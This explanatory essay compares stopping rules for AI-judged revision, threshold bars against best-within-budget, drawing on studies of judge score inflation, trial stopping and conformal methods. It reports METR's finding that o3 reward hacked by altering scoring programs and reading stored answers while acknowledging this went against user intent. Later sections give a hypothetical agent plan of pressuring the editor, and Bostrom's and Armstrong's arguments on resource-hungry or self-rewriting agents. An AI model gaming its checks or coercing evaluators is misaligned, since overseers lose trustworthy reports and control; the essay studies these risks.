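In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) used a judge to guide GPT-5.6 in revising patent drafts. With the model in its fastest mode, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds, compared with 6.33 when they simply asked the model to improve its draft. Across 22 sets of scores, the judge's were on average 1.85 points higher than a patent attorney's. The two agreed fairly well about the figures (correlation 0.83) but hardly at all about the strength of the claims (0.10), which define what a patent protects. The researchers therefore warn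 against assuming that an expert would see the same improvement from revision.

In *LLM Review* (2026), a study of creative writing with a small Llama model, the judge's scores closely matched human ratings, and most scores peaked after three rounds. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) ran twelve-turn conversations and checked code with tests and maths against known answers. Vague requests to improve often stopped helping after the first few turns, or made correct work wrong. More specific requests worked better, and in maths some of the gains came late.

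The first one or two revisions therefore seem the most useful. Later revisions made GPT-3.5's essays worse for readers, but it is less clear whether this happens with current models, because none of the experiments with the strongest models reports human scores for each round.

### What would each rule have delivered?

Here is a made-up sequence that follows the GPT-3.5 pattern:

| Version | Judge's score | Readers' score |
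|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Revision 1 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Revision 2 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Revision 3 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Revision 4 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Revision 5 | 8.4 | 6.1 |

With a bar of 7, the newspaper gets revision 1, and with a bar of 8, it gets revision 3. Readers rate both at 6.6. Best-within-budget with five rounds produces revision 5, which readers rate at 6.1, hardly better than the original. With a bar of 8.5, the newspaper gets nothing, or revision 5 if it falls back on the best version so far. A budget of two rounds produces the version readers rate highest, at 6.7.

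With the same limit on rounds, the threshold rule never delivers a later version than best-within-budget does, because the highest-scoring version can't come before the first one that passes. Delivering an earlier version helps if later revisions mainly exploit the judge, but hurts if they are really better, as GPT-4's later essays seemed to be.

Delivering the best version within a budget protects against revisions that the judge scores lower. In Alexander's experiment, 30 of the 147 runs fell below their first score at some point, and 16 ended below it. A system that always delivers the latest version would deliver those 16 lower-scoring final versions. Saving the highest-scoring version avoids this, although when scores are noisy, the highest score partly reflects luck.

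### Agents that can see the scoring program

An AI agent that can read or alter the program that calculates its score can raise the score without doing the task. This kind of cheating is usually called *reward hacking*. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, found many cases of it in OpenAI's o3 model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that changed the scoring program, looked up stored answers or interfered with the measurement of speed.

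METR ran o3 on two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST. RE-Bench has open-ended AI research problems, where an agent has a fixed amount of time to get the highest score it can and can usually check its score along the way. HCAST has a wider range of software tasks. Many of these have only two possible scores, and none allows a score above 1. RE-Bench therefore resembles delivering the best within a budget, with feedback, while HCAST is closer to stopping at "good enough".

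METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

We can't attribute the difference to the stopping rule, because the two benchmarks differed in other ways. On RE-Bench the agent could see the entire scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that connected the model to its tools was different. METR also searched for cheating differently. On RE-Bench, its staff read runs with suspiciously high scores, then every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, another model picked out suspicious runs for them to check. A fair comparison would give agents the same tasks and the same view of the scoring program, once with a passing score and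 once with an open-ended score.

The agents often seemed to understand what the user wanted. After one plan to cheat, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling o3 to use only methods the designer probably intended had little effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces figures for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% with that instruction. METR made only 20 runs with each set of instructions, so the increase could be chance. METR knew of only one case in which human testers, who were paid more for higher scores, did something similar.

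Newer models still exploit flaws in how their tasks are specified. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, including some without any programming, and found that all of the models did this.

### Submitting the same draft again

A writer can also gain from resubmitting a draft unchanged. Suppose a bad draft has a 10% chance of passing each time an editor reads it, because the editor's mood varies. If the writer can keep resubmitting it, the draft has an 88% chance of passing within 20 tries. The earlier formulas for precision don't cover this case, because they assume each draft is judged only once.

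To compare this with keeping the best of 20 scores, suppose the draft's true quality is 6 and each reading adds an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If each reading has a 10% chance of passing, the bar is about 7.3. The first passing score then averages 7.8 and the best of 20 averages 7.9, so both overstate the draft's quality by nearly two points.

The one advantage of best-within-budget is that the draft also has to beat its rivals. Against a rival worth 8 that gets a single reading, the bad draft wins 8% of the time if it also gets one reading, and 45% of the time if the writer keeps the best of 20. If the writer used the average of the 20 readings instead, the bad draft would win only about 3% of the time and would almost never reach the bar.

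All this assumes that the editor may judge the same draft differently each time. Another editor might always pass the same 10% of bad drafts and always reject the rest. Both pass 10% of bad drafts on a single reading, but resubmitting a rejected draft works only with the first editor. The newspaper can tell them apart by asking each to score the same drafts twice.

Scientists face a similar choice when a conference rejects their paper. Hatzel and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and a paper rejected by one had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. If that chance stayed the same at every later conference, 56% of rejected papers would get in within five more tries. The real figure for unchanged papers is probably lower, because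 the 15% is an average across papers with a good chance and papers with almost none.

Authors usually revise before they resubmit. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated this with language models as reviewers. After two rounds of revision, the reviewers had accepted every paper written by a model. After five rounds, they were still rejecting 5% of the human-written papers. The simulation doesn't show whether papers were accepted because they had improved, because they got lucky reviews, or because they suited the reviewers' tastes.

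### Clinical trials that stop early

Medical researchers have measured what happens when people repeatedly check a noisy result against a threshold. In a randomised trial, some patients get a new treatment and others get a placebo or an older treatment. Researchers often check the results before the planned end and may stop if the benefit already looks large enough, which can happen through a run of luck.

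*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that didn't. On average, the relative risk (the rate of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If a drug prevented 20% of deaths in the other trials, it would typically appear to prevent about 43% in the stopped trials.

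For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that hadn't stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit. The exaggeration was greatest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the exaggeration once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events.

In a letter to the journal, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) objected that sorting trials by their results had created the gap, because a trial stops early only when its observed benefit is large. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that the average over all trials is about right, and that leaving out the stopped ones would itself cause bias. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials together, the ratio was 0.85. Replying to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori accepted that neither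 comparison was perfect, but said the exaggeration was substantial with either figure or anything in between.

Much of the disagreement is about which average matters. If researchers run many trials of a useless drug, some will look good by luck and others bad, and the average measured effect will be close to zero. The trials that stop early for benefit all come from the lucky group. Someone who combines all the trials gets an accurate estimate of the effect, but a doctor who reads only about a stopped trial gets an exaggerated one. A newspaper that looks only at the score of the draft it prints likewise overestimates the draft's quality.

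Stopping a trial early can be right even if it exaggerates the estimated benefit. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming pointed out that statisticians can correct the estimate, and that it may be unethical to keep assigning patients to a worse treatment only to measure the benefit more precisely. A trial also adds new patients to the earlier ones, which reduces the effect of early luck, whereas a writer who resubmits a draft gets a new score each time.

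### A fresh judge for the final check

One remedy is to have the final version scored by a judge that took no part in the revisions. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, scoring each version in a new conversation was enough to bring GPT-3.5's scores close to the human ones. Some agent products now give the grader a separate context.

In the resubmission example, adding a second editor who makes independent mistakes at the same rate would cut the bad draft's chance of getting through from 88% to 9%. This works only if the second editor's verdict is final. If the writer can restart the whole process each time the second editor rejects the draft, it gets through within twenty rounds 84% of the time.

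If the newspaper saves every version, the best-within-budget rule gives a fresh judge more versions to choose from. In the table of revisions above, a judge who agreed with readers could choose revision 2. Under the threshold rule, that judge could only accept or reject the version that passed, or choose one of the few written before it.

A different model isn't always a better judge. Alexander found that models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other models did, but much of that gap came from models that gave everyone high scores. Opus 5.5 scored its own work 7 points lower than the others did. Developers also need to test the judge on examples they didn't use to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

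For questions with a definite answer, the judge can also work out its own answer before it sees the candidate's. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2% with this method. Those wrong answers came from models trained against a judge, not from revision within a conversation. The method also doesn't suit essays, which have no single right answer.

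### More judges

The newspaper could also ask nine editors and go with the majority. Whether this helps depends on what share of editors a draft appeals to:

| Share of editors who would pass the draft | Passes one editor | Passes a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

Voting works very well against a writer who resubmits until a draft passes by luck. The draft that had an 88% chance of passing a single editor within 20 tries would have only a 2% chance of passing a panel of nine. But if the writer learns from feedback how to please 60% of editors with a bad draft, the panel is more likely to pass it than a single editor is.

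In Iyengar's test, voting with nine verdicts helped on the science questions in GPQA but not on the maths problems in MATH-500. On GPQA, many wrong answers fooled fewer than half of the judges, so voting raised precision on 86% of questions, and average precision rose from 57% to 64%. On MATH-500, many wrong answers fooled most of the judges, so voting lowered precision on 61% of problems, although the average hardly changed.

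These figures don't count the extra verdicts against a budget. Iyengar also tested a fixed budget in which each verdict counted as much as generating another answer. Always using nine verdicts then did worse than always using one, even on GPQA, where nine verdicts fell 3.8 points short of the best possible split between answers and verdicts and one fell 2.6 points short. On MATH-500, the shortfalls were 1.7 points for nine verdicts and 0.1 for one.

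## Is it easier to set the bar or the budget?

A budget is easier to state and enforce than a bar, because anyone can count drafts, hours or dollars. Choosing a good budget is harder and takes much of the same testing as choosing a good bar.

To set a bar, the newspaper needs to know how good an essay with a given score really is and how often the model reaches that score. To set a budget, it needs to know what a draft costs and when more drafts stop helping.

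Suppose essays about the library score 8 on average and essays about a complicated tax dispute score 6. Both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the newspaper uses the same settings for both topics:

| | Library | Tax dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Bar of 7.5: average number of drafts | 1.2 | 741 |
| Bar of 7.5: average score delivered | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Budget of ten: average score delivered | 8.8 | 6.8 |

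The bar is too low for the library, where the newspaper accepts the first draft 84% of the time and so hardly selects at all. For the tax dispute, the model probably won't reach that same bar before the newspaper goes to press.

A budget of ten drafts can also be too large or too small. If 8 is good enough for the library essay, at least one of the first three drafts reaches it 88% of the time, and the newspaper then pays for at least seven more that it doesn't need. If the tax essay has to score 7, the chance that at least one of ten drafts is good enough is only 21%, compared with 68% for fifty.

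A badly set budget usually does less harm than a badly set bar, because the newspaper can't spend more than it planned and always has something to print. But when a search for a good enough essay keeps failing, the newspaper at least has a sign that the topic is hard. With a budget, it gets a tax essay every time and may not notice that the essay is poor.

### When the same score means different things

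Real reward models' scores also vary between tasks. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, the median score differed widely across 100 prompts, even with the same models, so Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi set a separate target for each prompt, at the top 1% of its scores. They chose that level to compete with best-of-N, because the best of N answers typically falls near the top 1/N.

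Their main method also requires users to say what a good answer is worth compared with the cost of making one. Users who can't say can choose a version in which they set only how close to the target an answer must be. With an acceptance rate of 90%, for example, the program stops at the first answer that scores within about 0.2 points of its estimate of the target.

A percentile bar is effectively a budget, because a bar at the top 10% takes ten drafts on average for every topic, whatever the scores mean. In the example above, that bar would be a score of 8.6 for the library and 6.6 for the tax dispute. The lower bar is sensible if the editor marks tax essays more harshly. But if the tax essays really are worse, the newspaper prints a bad essay because the others were even worse. Someone has to read some of the essays to find out which is the case, since the scores alone can't settle it.

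*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) is more optimistic about fixed bars. The researchers used Zephyr-7B-β, a small language model, to answer prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. A reward model scored each response's harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers concluded that a system can often stop improving harmlessness once it reaches such a threshold and concentrate on helpfulness. They also said that finding a suitable threshold for a given reward model isn't especially hard.

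The number −12 doesn't carry over to other systems, because it belongs to one reward model's scale and a generator that writes harmful responses more often would probably have more of them above the same bar. The final judgements also came from GPT-4 rather than people. The sample may have been very small, with only 20 responses in each of six score ranges, judging by the description. Even if 18 out of 20 were harmless, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The procedure is more useful than the number, because a developer can check some responses in each score range and see where quality levels off.

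In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view of how hard thresholds are to set. They study models that stop reasoning once they are confident enough, and argue that this only replaces the problem of setting a budget with that of setting a threshold. The threshold can be harder to set, because its value often has no obvious meaning. In their tests, different measures of confidence needed very different thresholds to reach the same error rate.

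### Changing the budget or the model changes the right bar

A bar that works well with many attempts can do harm with only one. Iyengar tested this on the scored software fixes from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per problem and no bar, 32.5% of the problems got a working fix. Requiring an estimated probability of success of at least 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the bar rejected about 23% of the working fixes. With one attempt, a bar can never help by this measure, because delivering nothing counts as a failure.

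The earlier example of the fact-checking editor shows why the best bar rises with the budget. As before, 30% of drafts are good, and the pass mark lets through 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. Suppose a stricter mark lets through 45% of good drafts and 1% of bad ones. If the newspaper picks at random among the drafts that qualify, it prints a good one this often:

| Drafts allowed | No bar | Pass mark | Stricter mark |
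|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 30% | 69% | 51% |
| 10 | 30% | 78% | 75% |
| 20 | 30% | 79% | 91% |

The stricter mark does better only when there are enough drafts that one is very likely to pass.

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, makes this choice from a small set of attempts that people or tests have already marked right or wrong. On the software problems, it used no bar for one attempt, a lenient bar for two and a stricter one for four or more. Averaged over different numbers of attempts, SPLIT solved 0.3 percentage points fewer problems than the best choice in hindsight, while a fixed bar of 0.5 solved 2.6 points fewer.

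The bar may also need to change when the generator does. Iyengar compared wrong answers to maths problems from a larger and a smaller Llama 3.1 model, using 19 reward models as judges. When the bar was the same for both, 16 of the 19 judges passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate bar for each model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce.

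The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong, so wrong answers could clear the old bar more easily. A newspaper that upgrades its model and keeps its bar could make the same mistake while its pass rate appears to improve. Resetting the bar works for judges that give scores, but a set of tests that only passes or fails a program has no bar to move, so the developer has to write better tests.

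### When do more attempts stop helping?

A budget doesn't depend on the judge's scale, but the right budget still depends on the judge and the difficulty of the task. If each draft has the same chance of being good, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one good draft is:

| Chance that a draft is good | Drafts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers are enough only if the judge can recognise the good draft. If the judge mistakes some bad drafts for good ones, the best number may be much smaller.

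A single budget for all tasks is therefore too large for some of them. In a simulation on programming problems from CodeContests, Iyengar stopped work on each problem as soon as a program passed the public tests. This saved 5% of the smallest budget and 25% of the largest, with almost the same success rate. Moving the savings to unsolved problems, and choosing which model should make each new attempt, raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small partly because most of the problems were never solved by any model, which left few that extra attempts could solve.

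The same difficulty arises when a model works on a single answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its operator has to decide how long it may continue. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example in which Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age in ten years' time. The right answer was 109. They interrupted the model at several points and asked for its answer, counting its progress in tokens, the word fragments that models write:

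| Tokens of reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 or 128 | 99 (his current age) |
| 256 | 112 |
| 384 | 119 |
| 512, 768 or 1,024 | 109 |

The model stopped on its own after 1,060 tokens. A budget of 256 tokens would have cut it off too early, and any budget above 512 would have let it keep working on an answer it already had.

Dong and colleagues then compared a fixed token budget with a learned stopping rule, which is a kind of bar. A small program computes a score from the model's provisional answers and ends the reasoning when the score passes a threshold. They tested 15 combinations of model and task. They set both rules to lose at most a chosen share of all questions, where a question is lost if the model would answer it correctly with full reasoning but doesn't with shortened reasoning.

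Neither rule was better in every case. On average, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of the tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. With a 5% limit on lost questions, the fixed budget saved Qwen3-32B 33.6% on simple arithmetic problems, and the learned rule saved 17 percentage points more. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved 14.3 points less than the budget.

Raising the limit from 5% to 20% changed which rule was better in 8 of the 15 combinations. The better rule also depended on the overhead of interrupting the model, because the learned rule requires repeated provisional answers and a fixed budget requires only one. An editor who reads every draft before ordering the next one takes on similar overhead.

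A bar for success doesn't limit the effort spent on hopeless tasks. All 175 systems in Iyengar's data failed to solve the same 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues add a second, lower confidence threshold that rises as the reasoning gets longer, and the model gives up if its confidence falls below it. They set this threshold to limit how often the model gives up on questions it would eventually have answered correctly.

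### Why do tests of algorithms use targets?

Researchers face the same choice when they compare optimisation algorithms. They can give each algorithm the same budget and compare the results, or set a target and count how many tries each one needs to reach it. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue for the target in *COCO*. COCO is a platform for testing algorithms that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function, and it counts how many inputs an algorithm has to try to reach the target.

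They prefer targets because a ratio of tries has a clear meaning. If one program needs a seventh as many tries as another, it is seven times as fast. A difference in final scores is harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance how much harder the better score was to reach. In the earlier example with exponential scores, doubling the number of drafts from 20 to 40 raises the average best score by 0.7 points. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the same doubling would raise it by only 0.2. The newspaper therefore couldn't reliably judge how much faster one writer is than another by comparing their best scores.

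Hansen and colleagues recognise that both kinds of test can fail. A program may solve the problem long before a generous budget runs out, so the result doesn't show how fast it was. If the target is too hard, the program may never reach it. Testers can then run it for longer or, if at least one run succeeds, estimate how long it would take with repeated restarts.

Even so, Hansen and colleagues find budgets easier to choose, and they describe a way to turn a budget into a target. Testers run a reference program and pick a budget, such as ten tries for each variable in the problem. The target is the easiest one that the reference program needs more tries than that, on average, to reach. A new program that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference. The newspaper could do the same with its old model, setting a bar for each topic slightly above what that model usually reaches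 in ten drafts. The bar would then depend on how good the old model was.

Their argument is about comparing searchers, not deciding when to stop a real search. COCO's designers also know the best possible value of each ordinary test function, so they can define a target by its distance from that value. We can't set a target that way for an essay about the library, because nobody knows the best possible score.

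### Setting the error rate instead

Another approach is to choose how often the system may fail and let data determine the threshold. *Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that does this using labelled examples, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, applied the idea to sampling from a language model. Their program builds up a set of answers:

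1. It samples an answer from the model.
2. It discards the answer if it is too similar to one already in the set, or if the model gave it too low a probability.
3. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or after 20 samples.

The two tests for discarding answers and the rule for stopping each have a threshold. To choose them, the program tries many combinations on prompts for which it can check the answers. For each combination it counts the failures, meaning prompts for which the set contains no acceptable answer. If there are $k$ failures in $n$ prompts and the highest tolerable failure rate is $\epsilon$, it calculates

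$$p = \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\epsilon) \le k\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. A combination qualifies when $p$ is small enough. If $\epsilon$ is 10% and the cutoff for $p$ is 5%, a single combination qualifies after 29 prompts with no failures, or 46 with one. Testing many combinations requires stronger evidence, because one of them might do well by luck. Among those that qualify, the program picks one that keeps the sets small and wastes few samples.

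With these settings, the method has at least a 95% chance of finding thresholds that produce a set with at least one acceptable answer for at least 90% of future prompts. The newspaper would get a handful of essays, probably including a printable one, but would still have to work out which one it was.

Two of the confidence scores that Quach and colleagues tested closely match the rules in this comparison. Their method sets a fixed budget when the score is the number of samples so far, and a bar when it is the score of the best answer so far. They tried both on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. For the same failure rates, the bar led to far fewer unnecessary samples after the first acceptable answer. On trivia it also produced sets of answers less than half as large, although the version with the bar discarded weak and repeated answers and the fixed budget didn't.

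Researchers have since applied similar methods to reasoning models and agents, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes. That paper adjusts the distribution of a model's answers instead of a stopping rule.

An error rate can also mean different things. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) considers a system that attempts each problem once and submits the answer only if its score is high enough. One guarantee limits wrong submissions as a share of *all* problems. With 300 labelled problems and a limit of 6.5%, the developer can use any bar that lets through at most 18 wrong answers. The expected rate on new problems is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%, though the rate in a particular test can be higher.

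That guarantee can be weaker than it sounds, because it counts errors as a share of all problems. A system that answers a tenth of the problems and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of only 5%. Limiting errors among the *submitted* answers is more demanding. To choose from ten possible bars and be 90% confident that the chosen bar keeps this error rate within 10%, a developer needs at least 44 submitted answers at that bar, even if all of them are correct. If only a third of answers pass the bar, the developer has to generate and score about 130.

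In practice, researchers often use much more data. Quach and colleagues used about 2,200 to 4,700 labelled prompts to choose the thresholds in each trial. Dong and colleagues also used calibration data to choose between the fixed budget and the learned rule. The option chosen this way saved at most 4 percentage points less than the better one on most tasks, but up to 11.6 points less on a task with only 99 calibration questions.

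None of these guarantees holds if the new tasks differ from the ones used for calibration. When Dong and colleagues moved a stopping rule from one set of questions to another, it exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating it on the new questions fixed the problem every time. Quach and colleagues exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on the last, and warn that the guarantee may not hold for a particular type of prompt. For example, a rule that works for 90% of essays overall could fail on most essays about tax.

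Some failures come from the generator or the check. If the model can't write a printable essay on 20% of topics, no bar can give the newspaper a printable essay 90% of the time. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about methods that sample answers, and adds that a loose definition of "acceptable" can admit misleading answers. For example, Quach and colleagues report that their automatic check accepted an X-ray report that placed scarring in the wrong lung, because the check didn't distinguish left from right.

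### How well do people set their own bars?

People who have to name a bar in advance may do worse than those who decide as they go. In *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025) paid 143 people to play 50 rounds of a game. Each round had ten boxes containing numbers, mostly between 10 and 90. Players opened the boxes one at a time, couldn't return to an earlier box, and earned a bonus only if they chose the highest number.

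One group just played. Before opening each box, the other two had to state the lowest number they would accept. This threshold was binding for one of these groups and only a plan for the other.

| Group | Chose the highest number | Average boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| No stated threshold | 46% | 5.1 |
| Enforced threshold | 38% | 3.6 |
| Threshold as a plan | 34% | 3.2 |

With the best strategy, players would have opened 5.9 boxes on average, so all three groups stopped too soon, and stating a threshold made this worse. The enforced thresholds averaged 66, which about one box in five reaches. Players became more accurate with practice, but their thresholds didn't improve.

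When the threshold was only a plan, players followed it for 21% of boxes. More often than not, they opened a box that met their threshold and moved on anyway. They were right 40% of the time when they ignored the threshold and 18% of the time when they followed it. These were different boxes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of ignoring the threshold.

Bugbee and Gonzalez conclude that people learn when to stop from experience rather than from explicit thresholds. The game was harsher than most writing tasks, since players earned nothing for choosing the second-best number and couldn't go back to an earlier box. They also had to choose a new threshold before every box, without knowing how the numbers were distributed. An editor who has already seen fifty scored drafts should find it easier to set a bar.

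### What to measure, and when to measure it again

A small trial on typical tasks can provide most of the information both rules need, as long as it uses the same generator as the real work. Iyengar used results from the oldest agents in a group to forecast how many software problems the group would solve. With small samples, the forecasts were far too low because the newer agents were much stronger.

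| What to measure | How to measure it | When to measure it again |
|---|---|---|
| What a score means | Have people or better tests check some work in each score range | The judge, the generator or the type of task changes |
| How often the generator reaches the bar | Score a sample of attempts for each type of task | The generator, its instructions or the type of task changes |
| What an attempt costs | Add up the money and time for making and judging it | Prices, computers or the length of the work change |
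| When more attempts stop helping | Compare the true quality of the work chosen from 1, 2, 5, 10 and more attempts | The judge, the generator or the difficulty of the tasks changes, or the same money buys more attempts |
| How often the whole system fails | Run it on labelled tasks that had no part in setting the bar or budget | Any of the above changes, and at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed |

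## What would each rule lead a capable planning agent to do?

So far a person or a program has applied the stopping rule from outside, and the writer doesn't need to know about it. Now suppose the newspaper tells an AI agent to "get the library essay to a score of 8" or "get the best score you can by six o'clock", and lets it plan the work. The agent can do research, write drafts, run helpers or talk to the editor, and it chooses whatever helps it carry out the instruction.

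The earlier limits on how far each rule can magnify a rare draft don't apply to such an agent, because it chooses its own methods and so isn't a fixed generator. If the newspaper runs an agent that is trying to get an 8 inside a program that stops at the first 8, the program ends the work but doesn't restrict how the agent gets the score.

The arguments about such agents assume they choose plans purely by expected consequences. Language models may not work that way, and the reward hacking METR observed doesn't show which goal, if any, the models were pursuing.

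### What does "at least 8" ask for?

"Score at least 8" describes a result, but a planner can rarely guarantee a result. Say the agent has four plans:

| Plan | Possible scores | Chance of 8 or more | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the current draft | 8.2, or 7 if unlucky | 95% | 8.1 |
| Check the facts first | 8.2, or 7 if unlucky | 99% | 8.2 |
| Try an experimental style | 10, or 1 if unlucky | 80% | 8.2 |
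| Pressure the editor into giving a 10 | 10, or 0 if unlucky | 99.9% | 10.0 |

An agent that wants to be as sure as possible of an 8 pressures the editor, and so does one that wants the highest expected score. If the agent only has to be 95% sure of an 8, every plan except the experimental style is acceptable. If it only needs an expected score of 8, all four plans are acceptable. The last two goals permit the harmless plans, but they also permit pressuring the editor, and they don't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses.

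The agent's reason for stopping at "good enough" also matters. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes two kinds of house seller. An *instrumental* satisficer accepts a good enough price because the time saved is worth more elsewhere, while a *genuine* satisficer would accept it even if the time had no other use. The paper argues against the case for genuine satisficing and redefines optimising to include the instrumental kind.

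An instrumental satisficer's bar rises as the penalty for each further draft falls. In the earlier example with exponential scores, the best bar was 3.0 when each draft carried a penalty of 0.05 points. If the penalty falls to a hundredth of that, the best bar rises to 7.6. An agent that stops only because of this penalty will therefore search much longer once faster drafting reduces it.

### Bostrom's ten paperclips

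The best-known argument that a finite target doesn't limit an agent comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises a version in which an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, since it may have miscounted or misremembered. It always values more certainty over stopping, so it keeps going, and may turn most of the available resources into equipment for checking. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*.

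The argument holds only if the agent maximises its probability of success, with no level that counts as enough, and more work keeps raising that probability. Checking raises it only if the agent can fix the problems it finds, because counting paperclips alone doesn't make more of them.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the library essay falls short, and each round of checking finds and fixes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. The chance of failure falls to 0.5%, then 0.05%, but never reaches zero, so an agent with no other use for its time and computers never stops checking.

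This changes quickly if the agent counts checking as a loss. If it treats each round as equivalent to losing 0.1 percentage points of probability, it stops after two rounds. Even if it treats a round as equivalent to losing only one chance in a billion, it stops after eight. These numbers are optimistic, because real checks would probably become harder as the remaining doubts became stranger, but they show how much the result depends on the agent having nothing else to lose. A participant in the reading group objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. But that cost falls on the owner, and it restrains the agent only if the agent's goal includes it or someone enforces a limit from outside.

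Asking the agent to be 95% sure removes the endless checking, because the current draft already meets that standard. A deadline also helps, because if the goal is an 8 in tonight's paper, checks after the paper is printed can't improve anything. The guide notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable. But until the deadline, an agent that wants to be as sure as possible still gains from every useful check.

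In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the more general claim behind the example, that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the guide quotes, replies that being smart isn't the same as wanting something, and that a desire to dominate comes from human evolution. This doesn't directly answer Bostrom, who also thinks intelligence and final goals can vary independently. The harder question is whether extra resources are worth acquiring for a goal as small as one essay. The paperclip example resolves this by assuming that the agent gives up nothing to get them.

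### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the satisficer a different goal, which is met once its *expected* utility reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the target is nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made ten, so it has no reason to keep counting them.

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this agent is still dangerous if it can rewrite itself. In general,

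$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U]$$

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to the new agent. Armstrong thinks this will often be the easier route for a self-improving agent, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser.

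Readers of the post replied that a satisficer gains nothing by changing if its current plan already reaches the target. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. The inequality supports the weaker conclusion that such an agent has no objection to becoming a maximiser. Whether it prefers to become one depends on its other options and on how it chooses among plans that reach the target.

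One commenter gave an example in which it does prefer to. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10.

1. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, her expected prize is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low.
2. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10. Her expected prize is then (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which is just enough.
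3. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

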